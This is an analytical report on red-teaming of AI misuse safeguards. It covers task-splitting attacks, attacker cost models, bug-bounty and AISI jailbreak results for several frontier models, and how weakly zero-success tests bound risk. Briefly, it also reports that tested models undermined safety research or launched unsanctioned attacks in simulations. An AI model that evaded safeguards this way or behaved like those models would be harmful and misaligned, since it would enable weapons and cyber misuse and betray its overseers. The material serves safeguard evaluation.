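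The method also has limits, because the user must know how to divide the task and combine the answers. In the extreme case, a model will supply every letter of the alphabet, but only someone who already knows the recipe can spell it out. A second, unguarded model can do some of this work. In the experiments of *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), weak models wrote malicious scripts more successfully with a frontier model's help on related harmless tasks than either kind of model did alone. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that the gain depends on the field, with only a modest gain for cybersecurity questions and a larger one for biology.

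Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that training open models on harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in a dangerous capability between those models and an unrestricted frontier model.

Account monitoring can link requests that a classifier evaluates separately, but it can't detect work done on another company's model or on the attacker's own computer.

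### Security as a matter of cost

Glukhov and colleagues want developers to treat filtering as a security problem, and don't conclude that it is pointless. People who work in computer security are used to problems without complete solutions. A bank vault is worth having even though a skilled crew with enough time could open it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models, arguing that a weakness matters in practice only if an attacker can exploit it "at a cost justified by its value".

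For someone who wants continuing access, a simple version of the calculation is that a bypass pays if

v × T × (1 − d) > C

where *v* is what a day of unrestricted help is worth to the attacker, *T* is the number of days before the developer repairs the hole, *d* is the share of the model's usefulness that the bypass destroys, and *C* is the cost of finding it. The loss *d* can be substantial. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found widespread evidence that jailbreaks make answers less useful, as Cunningham and colleagues later did with Claude.

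Suppose a bypass costs $20,000 to find, a day of access is worth $1,000, and using the bypass reduces the value of the answers by a quarter. If the developer blocks the bypass after two weeks, the attacker gets $10,500 worth of help and loses money. The attacker would break even after about 27 days. The developer can therefore deter this attacker by blocking bypasses sooner than that, even if they are no harder to find.

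*v* should include only what the guarded model adds to the alternatives, so the calculation depends on what else is available. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 at about $58 and found none for Fable 5. An attacker for whom Grok is good enough has no reason to spend anything on Fable 5, so the barrier then prevents misuse of Anthropic's model but does little to prevent the harm.

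Deterrence is harder when people share bypasses. One enthusiast may spend weeks finding a bypass because they enjoy the challenge and then publish it, after which *C* is close to zero for everyone else. Repair matters most at that point, and publication also helps the developer, which can read the same post. Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to work less well, since developers patch the widely circulated ones.

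The number of victims matters especially to criminals. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) models the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. A gang that can reuse one exploit against thousands of companies can therefore afford to spend much more on bypassing a filter than a gang with a single target.

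To judge how many attackers a barrier stops, a developer needs to know how *C* compares with the resources different people will commit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) outlines how to estimate this. Testers measure how many forbidden requests someone can get answered for a given amount of effort. The developer combines these results with estimates of how long attackers will persist and how their chance of success grows with time. These estimates are much less certain than the test results, because people who want to build a weapon rarely disclose what resources they would commit.

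Deterring most attackers may also not be enough. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss each time someone uses a model is at least

α × σ × λ

where *α* now stands for the chance that the user is an attacker, *σ* for the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden answer, and *λ* for the smallest loss such an answer causes. Deterrence reduces *α* and a stronger filter reduces *σ*. But if one use in a million is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed and each success costs $10 billion, the expected loss is still $100 per use, counting all the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why a success rate that would be excellent against fraud could be unacceptable for pandemic weapons.

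### Why the reply is weaker against states

The safety case focuses on novices with less than $30,000. A government can spend many times that on one bypass, and it may value the result for military rather than financial reasons. Closing its accounts is only a minor inconvenience, and the threat of prosecution does little to deter officials acting under orders.

A state can also take its time, and it has no reason to publish what it finds. The developer may therefore not learn that there is anything to repair, and *T* could last for months. If breaking the filter takes too many resources, a state can try to steal the weights, which Anthropic itself considers plausible for a determined government.

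States with weapons laboratories and expert staff may gain less from the model, which lowers *v*. This is somewhat reassuring about established programs, but less so about a government that has money and lacks the rare specialists whom a CB-2 model could replace.

### Single answers and gradual help

Fixing a filter after someone has bypassed it does more to limit misuse that requires ongoing help than misuse that requires a single piece of information. An attacker who has obtained a dangerous design still has it after the fix, so one day of access may be enough. A laboratory that wants help training a frontier model needs it for months, across thousands of problems, and each fix cuts off the help it has yet to receive.

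Building most weapons takes more than one answer, though. In a rough model by Sharma and colleagues, safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for processes with many steps. If an attacker had an even chance of getting each of ten necessary answers and only one attempt at each, the chance of getting all ten would be about one in 1,000. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are no longer independent, because a jailbreak that works on the first step will probably work on the tenth. Repeated attempts also improve the attacker's odds.

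Even a leaky filter slows machine-learning research, but the difficulty is deciding what to block. A competitor may not need a jailbreak, because it can send the ordinary programming to Fable 5 and keep the revealing parts for its own engineers or another model. A filter can limit the most specialized help, such as the design of a pretraining pipeline, but it would have to refuse a large share of all programmers to limit the rest.

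A few weeks' lead could also be worth millions of dollars to a large AI company competing with Anthropic, far more than a bypass is likely to cost. Such a company has contracts and a reputation to lose, and months of heavy use give Anthropic many chances to notice it. But these deterrents work best against companies that Anthropic can identify and sue.

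## Tests run or paid for by the developers

Developers estimate how hard a safeguard is to bypass mainly by paying people to attack it. The developer picks the tasks, decides what counts as success and usually publishes the result, so a claim such as "no universal jailbreak" means little unless readers know what the tasks were and what counted as success.

### The closed bounty of 2025

Sharma and colleagues ran the first large test of constitutional classifiers through HackerOne, a company that organizes bug bounties. They invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

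A language model graded the answers using a checklist for each question, drawn from the answers of a Claude model without refusal training. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of that model's answers. For most of the program, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more.

The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warned that the figure may be too high because it relies partly on the hours participants reported.

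None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five, and the best participant passed only six even with reports combined. The researchers thought the strongest reports had mostly exploited the grading, because a long, rambling answer could earn points without being very useful.

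One report did look like a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The researchers reasonably didn't blame the classifier, but a real attacker would still have benefited from the error.

A more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that blocks so much is much easier to defend than one that people would pay to use. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more usable version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it on 5,681 synthetic attacks of kinds left out of its training data. Fewer than 5% succeeded, compared with 86% against the same model without classifiers. But the researchers fixed these attacks in advance, so the test did not measure how well the classifiers stop someone who changes approach after being blocked.

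### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another's method was borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

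The total effort was similar to that in the closed bounty, so the number of hours of attack a system has withstood does not reliably predict whether it will withstand the next few thousand.

Anthropic pointed out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a novice making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses. Both points are fair, though the grader matters less if the attacker is a chemist who can judge the answers. The challenge was also harder in one respect, because a real attacker has more than a week.

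### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues used much the same method to test their system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe and a classifier. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions. The top reward was $35,000, with a bonus for answers that reached 75% of the unguarded model's detail.

Nobody passed on all eight questions, even at half the detail. One attack, which took 30 hours to develop, passed on more than five. The researchers call this a high-risk vulnerability. Their original pair of classifiers had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and four of those attacks passed on all eight questions. One attack on the exchange classifier also passed on all eight, after 100 hours of work. The earlier two-stage system, without the probe, had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts.

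The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the system were exactly as weak as the earlier two-stage system, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even the original pair would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting through 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, but they show that the bounty is weak evidence that the final system is stronger. It may well be stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues give technical reasons to expect that.

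According to a footnote in the same paper, no single attack in the bounty on the earlier two-stage system drew out answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. But experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The safeguards were the same, so the difference must have come from the attackers, their tools or the time they spent.

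### Fable 5's bounties and internal tests

For Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic replaced the questions with practical tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, creating ransomware or taking over a target system. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would probably be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", a much more modest goal than keeping them out permanently.

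Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran two bounties with Anthropic. In the public one, participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. By June 5, four days before the release, they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two narrow ones that worked on simpler tasks that also had legitimate uses. In the private bounty, vetted participants attacked Fable 5 itself. None of their 2,000 submissions succeeded, and Anthropic began paying testers by the hour to keep them interested.

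Participants had no access to the model's programming interface, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. This limit is particularly important because the experts who broke the earlier two-stage system had used automated tools. Participants also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic acknowledges both limits.

Anthropic's internal test partly filled this gap. The company built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training, gave it up to 400 turns and let it go back after a block. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 73% for Opus 4.7 and 57% for Opus 4.8, both with their default protections.

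Anthropic used the same attacker each time, so this is good evidence that the new safeguards were much stronger than the old ones. It is weaker evidence of how well they would withstand a skilled person. Anthropic had also trained the classifier on attacks from its internal automated attackers, possibly including this one, so the classifier may have been unusually well prepared for it. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this danger themselves and recommend regular tests by people alongside synthetic ones.

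The contractors mostly attacked the modified Opus 4.8. Trajectory Labs got it to exploit a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt a method that worked on an earlier version of the safeguards to the version Anthropic launched. It spent roughly five more days looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to get the model to write ransomware and failed. ALICE couldn't complete any of its tasks either, though it noticed that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently. Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no help with harmful single requests. Known jailbreaks are the easiest for a developer to prepare for, and the UK AI Security Institute got further with its own methods.

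Anthropic concluded that its cyber safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. That conclusion fits these results if "extremely difficult" means that one narrow jailbreak takes several days of expert work.

On ExploitBench, Anthropic had the model attempt exploits for 41 flaws, five times each in two test modes, without disguising the work. The safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 runs (99.3%). This shows how reliably they recognize open exploit-writing at some point in a long session, but it is very weak evidence of how well they would catch an attacker who is trying to hide.

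### Fable 5.1 and a different yardstick

In September Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers had reached the ceiling of its test for recognizing harmful cyber requests. Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The company had added seven tasks, removed two broken ones and run the test eight times on each model, so the new results aren't directly comparable with the 5% from June.

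Trajectory Labs, a contractor, tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It got no complete exploit from the model alone and found no universal jailbreak, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had divided a task into requests that the rules allowed. Four of these ten sessions produced a working exploit, with a less capable second model supplying the critical steps.

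Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. Running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would be an easy way to test this, and the results would be a better reason to dismiss the four exploits than an expectation is. The classifiers blocked the requests in which testers stated their goal, but a real attacker would have no reason to state it.

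Other testers got less. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan wrote its own tasks, which removes one source of bias, and ran an automated attacker on them. In 24 scenarios with known flaws, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws but never to write a working exploit. Gray Swan also asked 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

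Under Fable 5.1's rules, identifying flaws in source code no longer counted as a failure, so the bypass Amazon reported in June would probably not break them. Changes like this can make a safeguard look stronger without making it harder to get past, although Anthropic had good reasons for relaxing this rule.

Anthropic also changed its claim about jailbreaks. In June it reported that participants in the bounties had found no universal jailbreak. In September it said it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, and it works on a model that gives the attacker a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that took an expert a month to find might not qualify, so the September claim rules out less than the June one. The new severity scale is more useful, though,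 for deciding how urgently to respond.

Companies' results are hard to compare because they report different measures. VentureBeat, comparing system cards for the older models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, noted that Anthropic reported attack success rates over campaigns of up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a lower percentage on one company's card doesn't mean its model is safer.

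### What zero successes prove

If nobody succeeds in *n* attempts, the success rate could still be above zero. Suppose each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all *n* fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 198,000 attempts on the 2026 system, it gives an upper limit of 3/198,000, or about 1.5 universal jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts. If the true rate were higher, the chance of 198,000 straight failures would have been below 5%.

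A rate of 1.5 in 100,000 sounds tiny, but attackers can keep trying. Someone who made 100,000 equally good attempts at that rate would succeed with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.000015)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

At the bounty's average pace, 100,000 attempts would take one person about 22 weeks of full-time work. The true success rate, and with it the attacker's chance, may be far lower or even zero. But the test result is consistent with both a system that has no universal jailbreak and one that a patient attacker would probably break within half a year.

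The same calculation for the Fable 5 bounties gives looser limits:

| Test without a universal jailbreak | Attempts | Highest plausible rate | Attempts for an even chance at that rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe and classifier, 2026 | 198,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 45,700 |
| Public bounty on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 23,100 |
| Private bounty on Fable 5 | 2,000 | 150 in 100,000 | 460 |

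People attacked Fable 5 itself in only one of the three tests, the private bounty, which gives by far the weakest guarantee. Most of the reassurance about Fable 5 therefore depends on how closely the modified Opus 4.8 resembled it.

These figures assume that attempts are independent and equally good, but they are neither. People work on one idea for hours, changing it slightly each time. If the idea is hopeless, a thousand versions of it provide little more information than one. The 198,000 attempts are therefore equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and the real upper limit on the success rate is higher than 1.5 in 100,000.

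When Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of prompts from the 2025 bounty on a Claude model with no safeguards, only about 16% produced a passing answer, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the filter. If the same share applied in 2026, only about 32,000 of the 198,000 attempts could have succeeded even without a filter, and the upper limit on the success rate of well-made attempts would be about six times higher.

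Attackers also learn from failed attempts. VentureBeat reported a test by the security company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of the older GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in conversations with several turns. Testing only isolated prompts would have badly underestimated how often a persistent user could succeed.

Skill matters even more. If one person in a thousand could succeed within a week, a bounty with 183 participants might easily miss that person. None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.6% per person. In the public challenge that followed, one of 339 entrants succeeded, or about 0.3%. The two tests had different rules, but their results don't conflict. Even a much lower rate would leave some people able to break the safeguards of a product with millions of users.

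Some differences between bounties and real attacks make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Participants in the classifier bounties got feedback on their answers, and no bounty hunter had to fear prosecution. A developer watching for misuse might close an account long before its owner had made 100,000 attempts. The rule of three can't account for these differences, which is a reason to treat 78% as an illustration rather than a forecast.

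### What counts as success, and who decides

When Anthropic announced the 2025 results, Willison was disappointed that it had asked only for a universal jailbreak. He thought an attack that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues made their choice because a novice making a weapon can't tell when an answer is wrong, so occasional successes are of limited use. This reasoning is much less persuasive in cybersecurity, where one piece of ransomware is enough to do harm. Anthropic did report narrow jailbreaks separately in its account of Fable 5's bounties, which partly answers Willison.

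Whether a jailbreak counts as "universal" depends on how many questions it must pass and how much detail the answers must contain. Cunningham and colleagues first describe a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a field. The attack they found on their final system passed on at least six of eight, so it arguably fits that description, but they could report no universal jailbreak because their test required all eight. Nine reports in the 2025 bounty passed on more than six questions when half the detail was enough, and none did when the researchers required all of it.

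The rewards affect who takes part and what they report. The 2025 bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour, which is unlikely to attract many leading security experts. Participants also had no financial reason to improve an answer once it reached half the detail. The researchers corrected this in later rounds with the bonus for fuller answers. They also raised the rewards for universal attacks and cut those for narrower ones, which directs effort toward the most dangerous attacks but gives people less reason to report the others. The single high-risk vulnerability found in the final system is therefore not strictly comparable with the 13 found in the original pair, which participants attacked under the older rules. Someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may also prefer to keep it or sell it elsewhere.

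Anthropic needs favorable results to justify releasing its models, and it also decides which results count as favorable. It judged which entrant in the public challenge had a universal jailbreak, and whether Trajectory Labs' 11 reports were real breaks. There is no sign that it judged dishonestly. It announced that the public had beaten its classifiers, paid more prizes than it promised and published the footnote about the outside experts, none of which helped its case. But a company can be honest about every result and still choose tasks, time limits and definitions that make its product look good. The most damaging result in the 2026 paper came from people working outside the bounty's rules.

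## Tests by government institutes and other outsiders

Government testers have no model to sell, so they have less reason than a developer to want a safeguard to pass. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began work in 2023, has its own experts attack the safeguards of leading models. It still needs the companies' cooperation, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Until late 2025 it shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

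### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of this work. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it attacked, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests to the same model. The answers AISI obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI also measured how much effort the attacks took by trying to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first system. The second required a new jailbreak and over seven hours of work, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

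The comparison is encouraging, but it involves only two systems, and AISI doesn't name them or say whether the same company made both. Some of the 40-fold increase may also come from fixing a known jailbreak that the first developer had left working. If that developer had fixed it, AISI would have had to look for another, which might have taken an hour or a day. It would be rash to expect another increase of that size in the next six months.

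Seven hours is also a short time in absolute terms. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the second jailbreak would have cost $1,400 in labor. The main obstacle to such an attack is that few people have the skills and tools of AISI's team.

### Why some subjects are better protected than others

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that some systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

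AISI attributes these differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defenses. Using results from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability, measured by its scores on hard science questions, and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Many monitoring systems cover only one subject, and AISI notes that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to guard without blocking legitimate work.

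AISI gives no figure for help building frontier models. By its reasoning, such requests should be among the harder to guard against, because so much ordinary programming resembles them.

OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 fit this pattern. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI found that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber content. No outside source confirms these figures.

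Open-weight models are the hardest to protect because users can remove their safeguards and the developer can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded. Filtering the training data might help. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well and selectively in open-weight protein models, but that further training could undo it.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

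Two months later AISI tested GPT-5.5. It developed one jailbreak that drew forbidden content from the model on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long sessions where the model acts on its own with tools. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that the attack took six hours of expert work, and CNAS repeats the figure. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

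In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave AISI unusually deep access to test GPT-5.6. The testers could read the exact wording of the rules, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts while testing. They found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and some let the model complete long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits. OpenAI tried to block the jailbreaks found in each round, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

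A real attacker would not see the monitor's reasoning and would probably need longer, so "within hours" is a poor estimate of a criminal's effort. Testing with this access is still a good way to find out whether the weaknesses exist.

OpenAI had also run its own automated search for jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip. It tested its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of tasks about reproducing known software flaws. With the jailbreak, the model solved 10% of the tasks despite the safeguards, and none after repairs. But AISI's findings show that blocking one attack leaves others working.

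The same test also shows that a jailbreak need not make a model much worse. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's abilities. In Anthropic's research, disguises reduced Claude's accuracy on science questions much more, but these results show that developers can't rely on a similar loss for protection in cybersecurity.

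### What AISI found in Fable 5

Anthropic gave AISI the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, whereas most of Anthropic's contractors had attacked a modified Opus 4.8. Anthropic let AISI choose how to test the safeguards, and AISI used manual and automated attacks, along with probing by cybersecurity experts.

Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks, in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days of work, AISI extended it to longer sessions in which the model uses tools. In those sessions, the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but AISI could not reliably get it to complete a whole long task. AISI was working on changes it thought might succeed.

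AISI said these results were interim and came from a compressed testing period. Because it had to adapt its methods substantially to long tasks, it warned that the time taken was not directly comparable with its other tests and did not measure how strong Fable 5's safeguards were relative to others. AISI didn't specify in its published statement whether it could see the classifiers' verdicts, as it could with GPT-5.6. The statement covers only cybersecurity, not the biology filter or the limit on frontier LLM development.

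Testing was still under way when Anthropic released Fable 5. No post title on AISI's blog up to October 26, 2026 mentions the model's safeguards. The public therefore knows this finding through Anthropic's system card, which quotes AISI. OpenAI summarized AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 in its own words.

When AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 without these safeguards, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI starts the model inside the network, which has no active defenders, and the model has to link a series of exploits across several machines. Someone who can get only single answers out of Fable 5 would have to do much of that linking with other tools or by hand.

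Single answers can still be valuable. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers triggered consistently in all its tests of cyber ability. But nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests, and the conclusion holds only while the safeguards work. Once a jailbreak works, the user gets answers from the stronger model. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

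### Whether it was a universal jailbreak

Anthropic reported in the same system card that its bounties had produced no universal jailbreak. According to CNAS, after the release Anthropic called the bypass reported by Amazon "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Neither statement contradicts AISI's finding, since the first is about the bounty participants and the second is about Amazon's technique.

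Even a broader claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak could be defended under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic reserves the term for an attack that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and its test tasks range from a few actions to long sessions. AISI's jailbreak did not meet this definition because it could not reliably complete long tasks. AISI's own definition is looser. It requires an attack to work across a range of malicious requests, and the single-question jailbreak may well qualify. But AISI did not call it universal or report what share of requests it unlocked.

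Some of the confusion arises because people use "universal" for both breadth and depth. CNAS proposes judging breadth (how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for) separately from depth (whether it keeps working through long tasks). By that standard, the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was broad and deep, while the one for Fable 5 was apparently fairly broad but still shallow when Anthropic published the result.

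Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's contractors, spent its five-day search for a universal jailbreak trying to apply AISI's automated method to the modified Opus 4.8. Like AISI, it got some answers to single requests and made limited progress on longer tasks. This makes it less likely that AISI's partial success was a fluke.

Anthropic had expected its classifiers to hold for several days, but AISI's attack worked on single questions much sooner. For long tasks, AISI reported its results too early to confirm or refute Anthropic's prediction.

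### Results for newer models

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures come only from OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score poorly. If the 59% comes from similar prompts, the comparison exaggerates Astra's improvement. OpenAI tried to limit a related problem by using an attacker absent from training to write half the prompts in each test. It also reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns.

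The system card's tests leave out the classifiers and other production safeguards, which should stop some of the requests that get past the model. But without those safeguards, a refusal rate of 91.5% wouldn't be enough. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

AISI published a study of Astra on September 28 which found that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This result doesn't show how easily a malicious user could get past the safeguards.

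None of the post titles on AISI's blog up to late October are about the misuse safeguards of Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 either. AISI may have tested them privately, since it has often reported directly to companies. The public evidence on Fable 5.1 comes mostly from Anthropic and the testers it engaged.

AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CNAS lists both among the outside partners that test models before release. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability. Such a study helps show what help an attacker could get without using a closed model, but it doesn't show whether a closed model's safeguards hold.

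### How much of a system card outsiders can verify

Much of the evidence on Fable 5 appears in Anthropic's own system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines how far others could check the card. The researchers compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

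The researchers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. They found similar practices across the industry. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about how its model compares with competitors and whether test questions had leaked into its training data, though Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about the leaks.

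Results on safeguards are even harder to reproduce than ordinary benchmark scores. To repeat a bounty, an outsider would need the tasks, the grading rules and the attacks that came closest, and publishing those could help real attackers. A government institute can examine such material in private, but readers then have to trust the institute and trust the developer to report the institute's findings fairly.

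AISI found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Simula's researchers complain that Anthropic reported this and other declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They call this the clearest sign that the card makes the model look better than the evidence warrants. They saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

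Anthropic treated AISI's safeguard results more openly, placing them first among its tests of the cyber classifiers. But in the chapter's introduction, Anthropic calls jailbreaking the safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible", which doesn't convey that AISI had obtained forbidden answers within hours.

### What a sound evaluation would disclose

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, makes seven recommendations for better evidence. They were written for biology, but most would work equally well for cybersecurity.

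Two of them aim to make companies' results comparable. Developers should test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and give separate results for each kind of biological risk and for harmless requests that the safeguards block. They should also report in a standard form how easily testers got past the safeguards and how well the model performed afterward. OpenAI's CyberGym results for its own jailbreak of GPT-5.6 are a good example of such a performance measurement. AISI's statement on Fable 5 includes none, so readers can't tell how useful the answers were.

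The report also recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, because its safeguards may differ by platform or customer. For instance, a result for Fable 5 doesn't apply to Mythos 5.

Other recommendations are that developers should specify how their safeguards will become stronger as a model gets more useful for biological weapons, even before it crosses the next threshold. They should also report how they reassess the safeguards after new findings. Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier within weeks of AISI's test, so the June result describes an older system. With GPT-5.5, AISI found the flaw in the safeguards but could not check the final fix. In both cases, readers need to know whether anyone has repeated the attack on the current version.

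The last two recommendations are to give vetted researchers access to capable models and to add other oversight wherever a developer relaxes restrictions for them.

The report acknowledges that current evaluations focus mostly on model-level safeguards and don't fully cover others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. AISI's figures have a similar gap, because AISI doesn't report whether a company would have noticed an ordinary customer making the same attempts and closed the account before the seven hours were up. The report also outlines combined "safeguard levels" for judging whether protection is adequate against different kinds of attacker. These would be more useful than reporting only whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak.

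### Harder to break, but still breakable

According to AISI's published results, the best safeguards have become much harder to break than the weakest, but AISI's experts have found a way past all of them, at least in part.

| System | Subject | Expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, already public |
| Unnamed system, six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, newly developed |
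| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including long sessions |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round, including long tasks |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyber | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
| Fable 5, continued | Cyber | About two more days | Several steps of some long tasks, but no reliable completion |

These figures don't form a single trend. The first two concern biology and the rest cybersecurity, which is usually less well defended. AISI had inside information about GPT-5.6's safeguards that real attackers lack. Its methods also improved between the biology and cyber tests, when it announced its automated attack. Stronger safeguards may therefore have faced a stronger attacker, and the six hours for GPT-5.5 don't show that defenses had weakened since 2025.

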